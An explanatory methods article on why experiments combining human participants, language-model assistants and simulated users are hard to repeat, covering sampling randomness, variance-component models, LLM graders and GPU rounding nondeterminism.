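# Reproducing experiments that combine human participants, language models and simulation: sources of variance and remedies

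## Experiments that combine people, language models and simulation, and what it means to repeat one

A language model is a program that extends a text one small piece at a time, and a chat assistant is a language model that extends a dialogue with its user. Researchers can measure how much an assistant helps people by recruiting participants and observing them use it. Because human studies are slow and costly, many groups also run conversations in which a second language model plays the person, and they reuse records of old conversations when a new assistant comes out. Findings from these mixed studies are hard to repeat because the people differ from one study to the next, the wording of every reply is partly random, and the company that runs the assistant may change it before the study ends.

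A small invented study shows where problems arise in repeating this kind of experiment. Twenty participants each work with two assistants, A and B. The researchers have written six pairs of tasks, matching the difficulty within each pair as closely as they could. One pair, for example, asks for a weekend plan on a fixed budget, first for Lisbon and then for Prague in the other task. Each participant does one task from every pair with A and the other with B, and the researchers randomize both the assignment of tasks to assistants and the order. Each person therefore has 12 conversations, for a total of 240. The researchers then prompt a language model to play the participant. This simulated user holds 50 conversations with each assistant on each of the twelve tasks, 1,200 in total. The researchers record all the conversations in an interaction log, with settings and times, because they hope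 to compare a future assistant C with A and B without recruiting participants again.

Chance or change gets in at nearly every step:

- The twenty participants are one draw from all the people who might have signed up.
- The random draw hands some of them the slightly easier task of a pair with A, and others with B.
- A person can word the same request in many ways, and so can the simulated user.
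- Each assistant picks its words partly at random.
- The provider may update an assistant between the first week and the third.
- The simulated user may be more patient than real people, or state its needs more fully, in every conversation it holds.
- Whoever scores the finished plans makes mistakes.
- The log contains what people wrote in answer to A and B, and they would have written something else to C.

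### How an assistant's reply gets its words

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the assistant has written "To get there, take the" and only three tokens could plausibly come next.

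| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| bus | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| plane | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely words even more likely. Two independent runs would choose different words 49% of the time at T = 1 and 23% at T = 0.5.

Decoding turns the probabilities into a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here "train". A temperature of 0 normally means greedy decoding, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). Most systems therefore draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, which is called sampling. In theory greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but on a shared server small numerical differences in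 the scores can still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

The randomness in sampling comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. At T = 1, the three probabilities divide this range so that "train" covers 0 to 0.665, "bus" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "plane" covers the rest. If the generator's next number is 0.72, the decoder picks "bus", and a second run with the same seed gets 0.72 again and picks "bus" again. Changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt moves the boundaries, so the same seed can then pick a different word. At T = 0.5, for example, "train" covers 0 to 0.867, and 0.72 picks "train".

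A seed fixes the random draws, but the text can still change if anything else does. According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently across runs, two copies of a model produce the same text if they share the weights, the preceding text, the decoding method and the state of the random number generator, and if the computation returns equal scores. Users of a commercial assistant can seldom check this, because providers generally do not state how they decode (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*).

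### Why a conversation multiplies small differences

The model computes each token from the text before it, so an early difference between two runs affects the computation of every later token. If two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token while their texts matched, they would produce the same 200-token reply only about 13% of the time.

Most of those differences are harmless, but some change the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, which are language models that work through a programming task with tools. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then in one run the model planned to search for a particular piece of code, and in the other it planned to check the source code in general. In the first run it searched a single file and put its change in the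 wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median point of divergence was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower setting delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it.

Runs that diverge early can still reach the same outcome. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and found more distinct sequences of actions on tasks that took more steps (a correlation of 0.51). Yet agreement between runs at the second step barely predicted whether the majority answer would be right.

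A person in the conversation adds a second feedback loop, because the participant and the assistant each respond to what the other says. In one run, the assistant suggests the train and the participant asks about the fare. In another, it suggests the bus, and the same participant, who gets carsick, asks for another option. By the third turn, the two conversations may share only the opening message, and the assistant is working on a different problem in each.

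Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect with simulated users. They took 600 single-message instructions, cut each into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models attempted each version of each instruction ten times. Average scores fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. The gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller test on two models, a gap of around 30 points remained with both the assistant and the simulated user at temperature 0. Part of the widening comes from how the tasks are scored. Four of the six kinds of task are pass-fail, and pass-fail scores vary most when the chance of success is near 50%, so lowering a near-certain success rate towards 50% also spreads the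 results. Whatever the cause, one conversation per task is weak evidence of how well a model performs when its results vary this much.

The gap does not always widen. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* applied the same measures to question answering and found in its 2026 tests that the gap widened only when the models could look up documents, by 5.1 to 7.8 points for all ten models. Without lookup, the scores fell but the gap did not change.

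To test how much damage one reply can do, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which the user had given the task in pieces. They replaced a single earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's recorded messages. They chose 237 conversations that had gone worse than the one-message version. Among the 157 with pass-fail scoring, 48.4% contained at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success, although most of the replacements they tried changed nothing. Some of those failures would have become successes on a second attempt without any edit, but a check on one model, with unedited replays for comparison, still showed a gain from the editing itself. The design leaves out the user's reaction to the assistant, because the recorded user sends the same messages whatever the assistant now replies,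 whereas a real person would have adapted.

Compounding also has limits. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the word probabilities of several models were from those of a reference model at each turn of a conversation. Some of the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The distance settled at a level typical of each model instead of continuing to grow. The conversations were short, and the reference was another model, GPT-4.1. Still, the result is consistent with the branching described above, because two conversations can stay equally close to normal behaviour while differing entirely in content.

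Human participants are harder to reset than the other parts of a study. Hydari and Iqbal count a human response among the inputs that researchers must freeze or replay for a second run to be the same experiment. Engineers can freeze a database, but a participant who has already planned the weekend in Lisbon remembers what the assistant suggested and what she learned about how to ask. The example uses matched pairs for this reason. If each person had done the same task with A and then with B, they would have been better prepared when they used B.

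### Recomputation, rerun and replication

To "repeat" the example study could mean at least three different things.

| Level | What stays the same | What is new | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Stored data and analysis code | Nothing | Identical numbers |
| Rerun | Procedure, tasks, prompts and models | The conversations | A similar distribution of scores |
| Replication | The research question | The participants, and often the tasks or assistants | The same conclusion |

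If a language model graded the 1,440 conversations, recomputation needs the stored grades to reproduce the published figures exactly. Asking the model to grade the conversations again would be a rerun of the grading, which introduces new random variation. An analysis that draws random samples also needs its seed to be stored.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) suggests judging whether a rerun gave similar results by how close the two averages are, how alike the spreads are, and how likely it is that both sets of results came from the same distribution. These criteria can disagree. Suppose the simulated user succeeds with assistant A in 62% of conversations the first time and 58% the second, with 600 conversations each time. If the conversations are independent, chance alone produces a typical difference of 2.8 percentage points, so a gap of 4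 is unremarkable. With 6,000 conversations each time, the typical difference is 0.9 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that something had changed.

Researchers cannot rerun the 240 human conversations. They can recompute the results, or they can recruit twenty new people and run a replication. The replication's numbers will differ, so the useful test is whether the conclusion still holds, for instance that people finish more tasks with B than with A. Even this is awkward if A is no longer available, because the new study must then use a different product.

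Plain words such as "rerun" are useful here because fields define "reproduce" and "replicate" differently. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) surveyed this usage and found groups with terminologies "in utter contradiction with each other". The National Academies define reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used the two words the other way round until it swapped them in 2020 (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). It left the badges on older papers unchanged, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2018 means what "Results Reproduced" means now.

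Some conflicts remained after the exchange. If another team uses the example's prompts and code to generate 1,200 new simulated conversations, it has reproduced the result under ACM's current definition, because it used the original authors' materials, but replicated it under the National Academies' definition, because the data are new.

### What averaging repairs

Random error raises the result in some runs and lowers it in others, so averaging many runs reduces it. The typical random error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent observations, so four times as many independent conversations halve it. Systematic error shifts every result in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce it. If b is the systematic error, σ the spread of single observations and n their number, the expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/n, and only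 the second term falls as n grows.

Suppose that people succeed with assistant A 60% of the time and the simulated user, being more patient, succeeds 68% of the time. As an estimate of the human rate, the result from 100 simulated conversations has a typical error of 9.3 points. With 10,000 conversations the error falls to 8.0 points, and more conversations would barely reduce it because the simulated user's rate is itself 8 points too high. The results look far more trustworthy, however, because repeated runs now agree to within half a point. The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target, on which a tight cluster of arrows can be well away from the centre. In a comparison between assistants, the error may cancel if the simulated user's patience adds 8 points to both A and B. If it adds 8 points to one and 2 to the other, the estimated difference is wrong by 6 points.

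Averaging also cannot correct for a change in the assistant during the study, because the average would mix results from the old and new systems and describe neither. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models can change while their version names stay the same.

Experimenters who fix the seed still need to average over several seeds. A seeded experiment may return 64% every time even if that is unusually high for a system that averages 60% across seeds, because every run repeats the same random error. Fixing the seed helps a programmer check whether a code change altered anything, but it misleads readers who take the perfect agreement between runs for accuracy.

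Whether an error counts as random also depends on what the researchers add, such as participants or tasks. If they keep recruiting, one participant's impatience is random error, because the next person may be calm. If they give the same twenty people more tasks, that impatience recurs in every conversation the participant holds, and extra conversations do little to average it out.

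## Dividing the variance: a statistical model with a worked example

Averaging reduces random error from different sources at different rates. In the invented study, 240 conversations average out random variation in word choice fairly well, but differences between people and between tasks average out less well because there are only twenty people and six pairs of tasks. Researchers can use a statistical model with a separate term for each source to estimate how much each contributes to the error, and whether they would gain more by recruiting more people, writing more tasks or repeating conversations.

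### A model for one difference between assistants

Suppose that graders give every finished plan a score between 0 and 1. For each participant and each pair of tasks, the researchers subtract the score of the plan made with A from the score of the plan made with B. Twenty participants and six pairs give 120 differences, and their average estimates how much better people do with B. The model writes a single difference as a sum:

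dₚₜₖ = δ + uₚ + vₜ + wₚₜ + eₚₜₖ

- δ is the true average difference, over all the people and tasks that the researchers want to draw conclusions about.
- uₚ is how much more (or less) participant p gains from B than the average person does. Someone who dislikes long answers may do better with whichever assistant is brief.
- vₜ is how much more (or less) B helps with task pair t than with the average pair. B may be good at budgets and poor at train times.
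- wₚₜ belongs to one person with one pair of tasks. A participant who used to live in Lisbon hardly needs an assistant for that plan. The term also absorbs the luck of the draw that gives some people the easier task of a pair with A.
- eₚₜₖ covers whatever would change if the same person could have the same two conversations afresh, such as the assistants' random choice of words, the participant's phrasing or a grader's slip. The index k numbers the repeats.

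Statisticians call the variance of each random term a variance component. The model has no term for a participant's general planning skill, because a good planner scores higher with both assistants and the subtraction removes that advantage. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive the same result for experiments in which every participant takes part in both conditions.

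### From one difference to the average

Let P be the number of participants, T the number of task pairs and K the number of repeats. One person's u is the same in all of that person's differences, so the average contains only P separate values of u, however many tasks each person does. It contains T values of v, PT values of w and PTK values of e. The mean of n independent values has 1/n of the variance of a single value, and the variances of independent terms add up. The variance of the average difference is therefore

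σ²(participant)/P + σ²(task)/T + σ²(participant×task)/(PT) + σ²(sampling)/(PTK)

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between a study's average and δ. With invented variance components of 0.04 for participants, 0.02 for tasks, 0.06 for participant-by-task and 0.18 for sampling, the example study has a variance of 0.04/20 + 0.02/6 + 0.06/120 + 0.18/120 = 0.00733 and a standard error of 0.086. The table compares this study with three larger designs and lists the four contributions to each variance in thousandths.

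| Design | Conversations | Participants | Tasks | Participant × task | Sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 6 pairs, 1 repeat | 240 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.086 |
| Ten repeats of everything | 2,400 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.077 |
| 80 people | 960 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.066 |
| 24 task pairs | 960 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.058 |

Sampling makes up 60% of the variance of a single difference but only 20% of the variance of the average, because the study averages over 120 differences. The share due to tasks rises from 7% to 45%, because there are only six pairs. More repeats reduce only the sampling term. Even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.076, and the first ten achieve about nine tenths of the possible gain.

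Ten repeats are possible only in simulation, since people remember their first attempt. The ten-repeat row of the table assumes twenty simulated users, one modelled on each participant, whose scores vary as people's do. The example study has only one simulated user. If it behaves like one consistent person, P is 1, and the standard error for people in general is about 0.23 even with 1,200 conversations, mostly because the participant component is not divided.

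Having everyone use both assistants also keeps differences in general skill from adding to the variance. Suppose general skill has a variance of 0.05. If ten participants had used only A and the other ten only B, skill would have added 0.05/10 for each assistant, or 0.01 in total, which is more than the four existing terms combined.

Quadrupling the tasks helps more than quadrupling the people here because the study has so few tasks. Judd and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that when two samples have similar variance components, enlarging the smaller one usually helps more. Researchers often enlarge the larger one instead. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets, the people or items that participants respond to.

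Twenty-four pairs would mean 48 conversations for each participant, too many for most studies. The researchers could instead split the twenty people into four groups of five and give each group its own six pairs. Each person would still have 12 conversations, for the same total of 240, but the study would cover 24 pairs. The standard error would fall to 0.070, nearly as low as with 80 participants, though the researchers would have to write 18 more pairs of tasks.

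*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a methods paper from psychology, seems to give different advice. It recommends adding people rather than trials to increase statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference). The example supports this if a trial is another measurement of the same thing, since 80 people do better than ten repeats. But a new task also widens the sample of tasks.

The human study cannot estimate 0.06 and 0.18 separately. Each participant does each pair once, so only the sum, 0.24, can be estimated. This doesn't change the standard error, but it makes the effect of repeats hard to predict. Ten repeats would lower the standard error to 0.074 if the whole 0.24 came from sampling, and would leave it at 0.086 if none of it did. Separating the two components requires at least two repeats per person and task. A small simulated pilot can provide these for simulated users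 but not for people.

### Fixed and random factors

The formula treats participants and tasks as random factors, meaning that those in the study represent others the researchers might have used. A fixed factor has only the levels that the researchers chose and care about. The assistant is a fixed factor in the example because the question is about A and B, not assistants in general.

Researchers could also treat the six task pairs as fixed, which removes the task term from the formula and lowers the standard error from 0.086 to 0.063 without any new data. Suppose B scores 15 points higher on a 100-point scale. If tasks are treated as random, a rough 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −2 to 32 points, so B may be no better. If they are treated as fixed, the interval runs from 3 to 27, and B looks clearly better. This second interval is correct only for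 the claim that people like these would do better with B on these six pairs of tasks.

Many researchers make this choice without noticing. The usual analysis averages each participant's six differences and runs a t-test on the twenty averages. Because everyone did the same six pairs, the spread among the averages doesn't show how the result would change with other tasks, and the test gives the smaller standard error of 0.063. More elaborate software doesn't prevent the mistake. Judd and colleagues found published analyses that modelled shared items as if each participant had a separate set, which in effect ignores the variation between items.

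Psychologists met this problem early, in experiments with words. A researcher might compare how fast people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and test the difference across participants only. The result may hold for other people who read the same forty words but fail for other nouns and verbs. Herbert H. Clark named the mistake in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. In 1976 Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulated experiments to measure how often such tests find an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases the rate was at least ten times the intended one, so a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of at least 50%. They also found that tests that allow for variation across both participants and words become very conservative when one of the variances is small.

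Educational researchers developed similar mathematics while working on the problem of marking exams. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variance of a score among people, tasks, raters and their combinations. A G study estimates these components. A D study (for "decision") then puts them into a formula like the one above to predict how precise other designs would be. The table of four designs is a small D study.

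The theory's main summary statistic is the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the people or texts being scored. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) shows how much the coefficient depends on what is treated as fixed. Thirty learners of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven language models scored all 120 texts. For one model's score on one email, the variance components that affect the ranking of students were 0.345 for students, 0.433 for student-by-task, 0.021 for student-by-rater and 0.396 for the remainder.

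If the email task is treated as fixed, the student-by-task component counts as signal, because the aim is only to find out who wrote this email well. The coefficient is (0.345 + 0.433)/1.195 = 0.65. If tasks are treated as random, the same component counts as error, because a student who did well on this email may do badly on the next, and the coefficient drops to 0.345/1.195 = 0.29. The coefficients for human raters fell less, but still considerably, from 0.75 to 0.57 on the stories and from 0.85 to 0.54 on the emails. The usual measure of agreement between raters corresponds to the fixed version, so two raters can agree closely on a score that is a poor predictor of how well a student will write the next email.

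Researchers must also choose whether to treat the language models in a study as fixed or random. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt wordings as random. He treats models as fixed because researchers usually pick them on purpose, and temperature as fixed because it resembles a drug dose. Results from a fixed panel of models describe only that panel, so if a provider retires one of the models, the statistical analysis does not guarantee that its replacement would give the same answer.

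### Measured shares of the variance

Several teams have estimated variance components for language models that grade or label text. In the example study, these estimates are relevant mainly to the grading of the plans.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from different providers the same transcripts of 1,946 conference calls, in which company managers answered analysts' questions. The models scored each transcript on thirteen measures, such as sentiment, political risk and integrity, with identical instructions and a temperature of 0. Averaged over the measures, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32.2% came from differences between models that varied from call to call, plus any random noise. Each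 model scored each call only once, so the design can't separate these call-specific differences from noise, just as the human study can't separate participant-by-task variance from sampling variance.

Agreement between models depended heavily on the measure. Calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment, 13% in integrity and 4% in the proportion of specific words such as names, dates and amounts. Agreement was lowest on this last measure, although its explicit counting rule should have made it the easiest. The models disagreed about what to count and reported very different totals for the length of the text. Substituting the true word count raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. A low temperature could not reduce these disagreements, because they were between models rather than between runs.

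Averaging the seven models' scores improved the rankings more than the absolute scores. The coefficient averaged 0.84 for rankings and 0.72 for absolute scores if the seven models are treated as a sample from a wider set. A model that scores every text too high by the same amount raises the average scores but doesn't change their order, so a study that tests whether scores pass a fixed threshold needs more graders than one that only ranks texts.

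Messing decomposed two benchmarks and found quite different patterns. The first, AILuminate, tests whether models respond safely to dangerous requests. Three language models judged 141 responses, with several wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, differences between responses within the same category of hazard for 20.8%, judges' disagreement about particular responses for 16.7%, and the effect of wording on individual judges for 12.4%. Noise between repeats contributed less than 0.5%. This noise was large for a single response, but averaging divided its variance by thousands of calls, as the example divides its sampling component by 120.

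The second was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so it needed no judge. Differences between questions on the same subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Messing left out a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter as the answer, because the system cut off many of the replies. If he had counted those replies as wrong, the prompt terms would have accounted for 70%.

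Neither result supports repeating identical calls. On the safety test, moving from one judge and one wording to three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from spending the same number of calls on new questions and then new wordings.

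Ignoring these components makes intervals too narrow, and collecting more data can make their coverage worse. Messing took votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and had language models judge the same pairs. With one judge and one wording, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, because the added comparisons had narrowed the intervals around that one judge's results.

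He also reanalysed the public ranking for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line. The ranking's published intervals reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After he allowed for variation between tasks and between the programs that connect a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

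The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the arithmetic with 7,200 artificial ratings of 120 short texts, generated as if three models had each used four wordings of a scoring guide five times. Its figures therefore do not measure real models. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect). The generalizability coefficient of a single rating was only 0.74, because other wordings and models ranked the texts differently. Five runs with the same model and wording raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. Using all twelve combinations of model and wording raised it to 0.93, or 0.98 if the three models were treated as fixed.

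Kishore also deliberately biased the artificial models to score longer texts higher than human raters did. Because all the models shared this bias, it counted as agreement and raised the coefficient, and only a comparison with the human scores revealed it.

One older study suggests that the participant-by-task term deserves attention when the participants are people. Judd and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences in how generously people rated faces overall explained 15% of the variance, differences between the faces explained 26%, and particular people's tastes for particular faces explained 33%. Rating a face is very different from planning a weekend with an assistant, so these figures don't indicate how large the components in the example would be.

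The results on judges suggest that the example's formula needs a term for the choice of grader. If a single language model grades all 240 plans, its general leniency cancels when the researchers subtract A from B, but any preference for B's style remains. Suppose that this preference has a variance of 0.01 across the graders that the researchers might have used. Using one grader adds the full 0.01 to the variance of the estimated difference and raises its standard error from 0.086 to 0.132. With three graders, the standard error is 0.103. More participants would not reduce this part of the error. Messing's 43.8% can't supply the real variance of the preference, because it describes the level of safety scores and his model has no term for judges who favour particular systems.

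### When the assumptions fail

The model adds its terms, which works badly near the ends of a scale. If people already score 0.95 with A on an easy task, B cannot add 20 points there. The average difference therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, and a replication with harder ones may find a larger advantage for B. Some data do not fit a sum of effects in any form. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, two of the seven models gave a political-risk score of exactly zero to more than 99% of calls, and the researchers had to drop them from that measure. Milder violations may matter less. When Messing simulated four kinds of departure from his assumptions, the bias was at most 9%.

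Independence is harder to defend in a study with people. The calculation assumes that one conversation doesn't affect the next, but participants learn. Someone who discovers in the third conversation that B gives better plans when asked for a table will ask for one in every later conversation with B. Random ordering keeps practice from favouring either assistant on average, but it doesn't make the later results independent. Missing data can also cause bias. Judd and colleagues note that the estimates stay unbiased only if the losses are random, and call this "a highly dubious assumption". For example, a participant who quits after three useless answers from A removes the conversations in which A would have scored worst.

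Six task pairs are also too few to show how much tasks vary. The researchers must estimate the variance components from the same small study, so the standard error is itself uncertain. The Satterthwaite approximation, a standard correction that Judd and colleagues use, raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.3 in the example and widens the interval around 15 points to between −5 and 35. In Kishore's artificial data, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Song and colleagues had only two tasks of each type, and some of their variance estimates came out negative. Because a variance can't be negative, they set those estimates to zero, but such a zero is weak evidence that the tasks were equally hard.

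Adding more tasks would not correct a biased choice of tasks. Researchers usually write their own tasks and rarely sample them at random from everything people ask assistants to do. Six weekend-planning tasks written by one team resemble each other more than six requests from the public would. Treating the tasks as random therefore accounts only for variation among tasks that this team might have written, and the result may not apply to tax forms or medical questions.

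Pass-fail scores need separate treatment because their sampling variance depends on the success rate. A conversation that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the difference between two conversations has a sampling variance of 0.18 if both succeed 90% of the time and 0.50 if both succeed half the time. Using 0.50 instead of 0.18 raises the example's standard error to 0.100, and ten repeats reduce it to 0.079. Repeats therefore help more than the original figures suggest when a pass-fail task succeeds about half the time. Analysts can also fit a logistic model, which describes the odds of success instead of the score. When Messing did this for MMLU, the questions' share of the variance hardly changed, from 72.2% to 71.4%, but the prompts' share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

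## Repeated runs of an unchanged model: randomness from sampling and from hardware

Researchers can measure how much the assistant contributes to the sampling component without recruiting participants, by sending one model the same text many times. Rounding makes the replies vary even at a temperature of 0, which should in theory eliminate this contribution.

### From a rounding error to a different word

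Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010.

Language models often run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format so coarse that the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if one of them is added to 1 first.

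A model adds up long lists of products to compute each token, and on a server the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is:

1. The server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.
2. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores. A large batch contains enough separate sums to keep them all busy, so each core can do whole sums alone. With a small batch some cores would be idle, so the program for that operation, known as a kernel, may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results.
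3. Splitting changes the order. One core might compute (1000 + 4) + 4 and get 1000, while two cores compute 1000 + (4 + 4) and get 1010.
4. The differences carry through to the scores of the candidate tokens, where they matter only if two tokens nearly tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run they had 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked the other word.
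5. From that word on, the two replies part.

### Other users' requests or parallel threads

Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation for the variation, which is that a GPU's cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions changes from run to run. Horace He quoted their sentence and disputed it in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025).

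He agrees that rounding is the underlying problem and that some kernels add results in order of arrival. But the kernels that generate text almost never work this way. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server would also return the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but its users can't arrange that because they don't control what other people send. In his account, the kernels lack batch invariance, the property that a request gets the same numerical result whatever else is in the batch.

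He's team asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is good evidence for He's account, since the team changed only the kernels.

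The new kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size. For attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, they split the list of entries into pieces of a fixed length. A list of 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many tokens the server is processing. The new kernels are slower because they can no longer adapt to the load. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to write 1,000 short replies.

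### Precision, hardware and software

Researchers who run a model themselves can choose the batch size, but another team may not have the same machines. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran all twelve combinations in BF16 and in two more precise formats, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, across the twelve combinations.

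| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer and so encounter many more near-ties. The test has only 30 problems, which helps explain the largest figure. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each problem and attempted them all afresh in every configuration, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. For the least stable model, changing the hardware therefore had about as much effect as a new attempt at every problem. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the BF16 figures were between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

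FP32 nearly removes the variation but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations, whereas in BF16 over 90% of the first model's answers to MATH500 differed.

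They also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged many runs. On the AIME, the standard deviation across six configurations was at most 1.9 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.9 with 64. They attribute this variation mainly to limited precision, but random sampling alone could produce standard deviations of up to 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 with 64. With 64 runs, FP32 was also no more stable than BF16 for the first model. A change of hardware seems to act much like a change of seed here, so averaging over sampled runs reduces the variation from both.

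Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often rounding differences coincide with a near-tie between the two highest-scoring tokens. They ran three models at temperature 0 on three types of Nvidia GPU. In BF16, the models produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. Switching GPU type changed the gap between the two highest scores by a median of 0.063. For gaps this small, the share of tokens with a gap below x was roughly 0.1x.

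These figures give a rough estimate of how often a reply changes. About 0.6% of tokens have a gap below 0.063, and the shift favours the second-placed token half the time, so the chance of a flip is about 0.0032 per token. For a reply of 200 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − 0.0032)²⁰⁰ ≈ 47%

With LayerCast the typical shift was about 0.00002, which by the same calculation would change roughly one reply in 5,000. More precision makes flips proportionally rarer but cannot eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the order of the additions in the model's main matrix calculations on every type of GPU. The text was identical in eleven of their twelve tests, and in the twelfth it differed on one problem.

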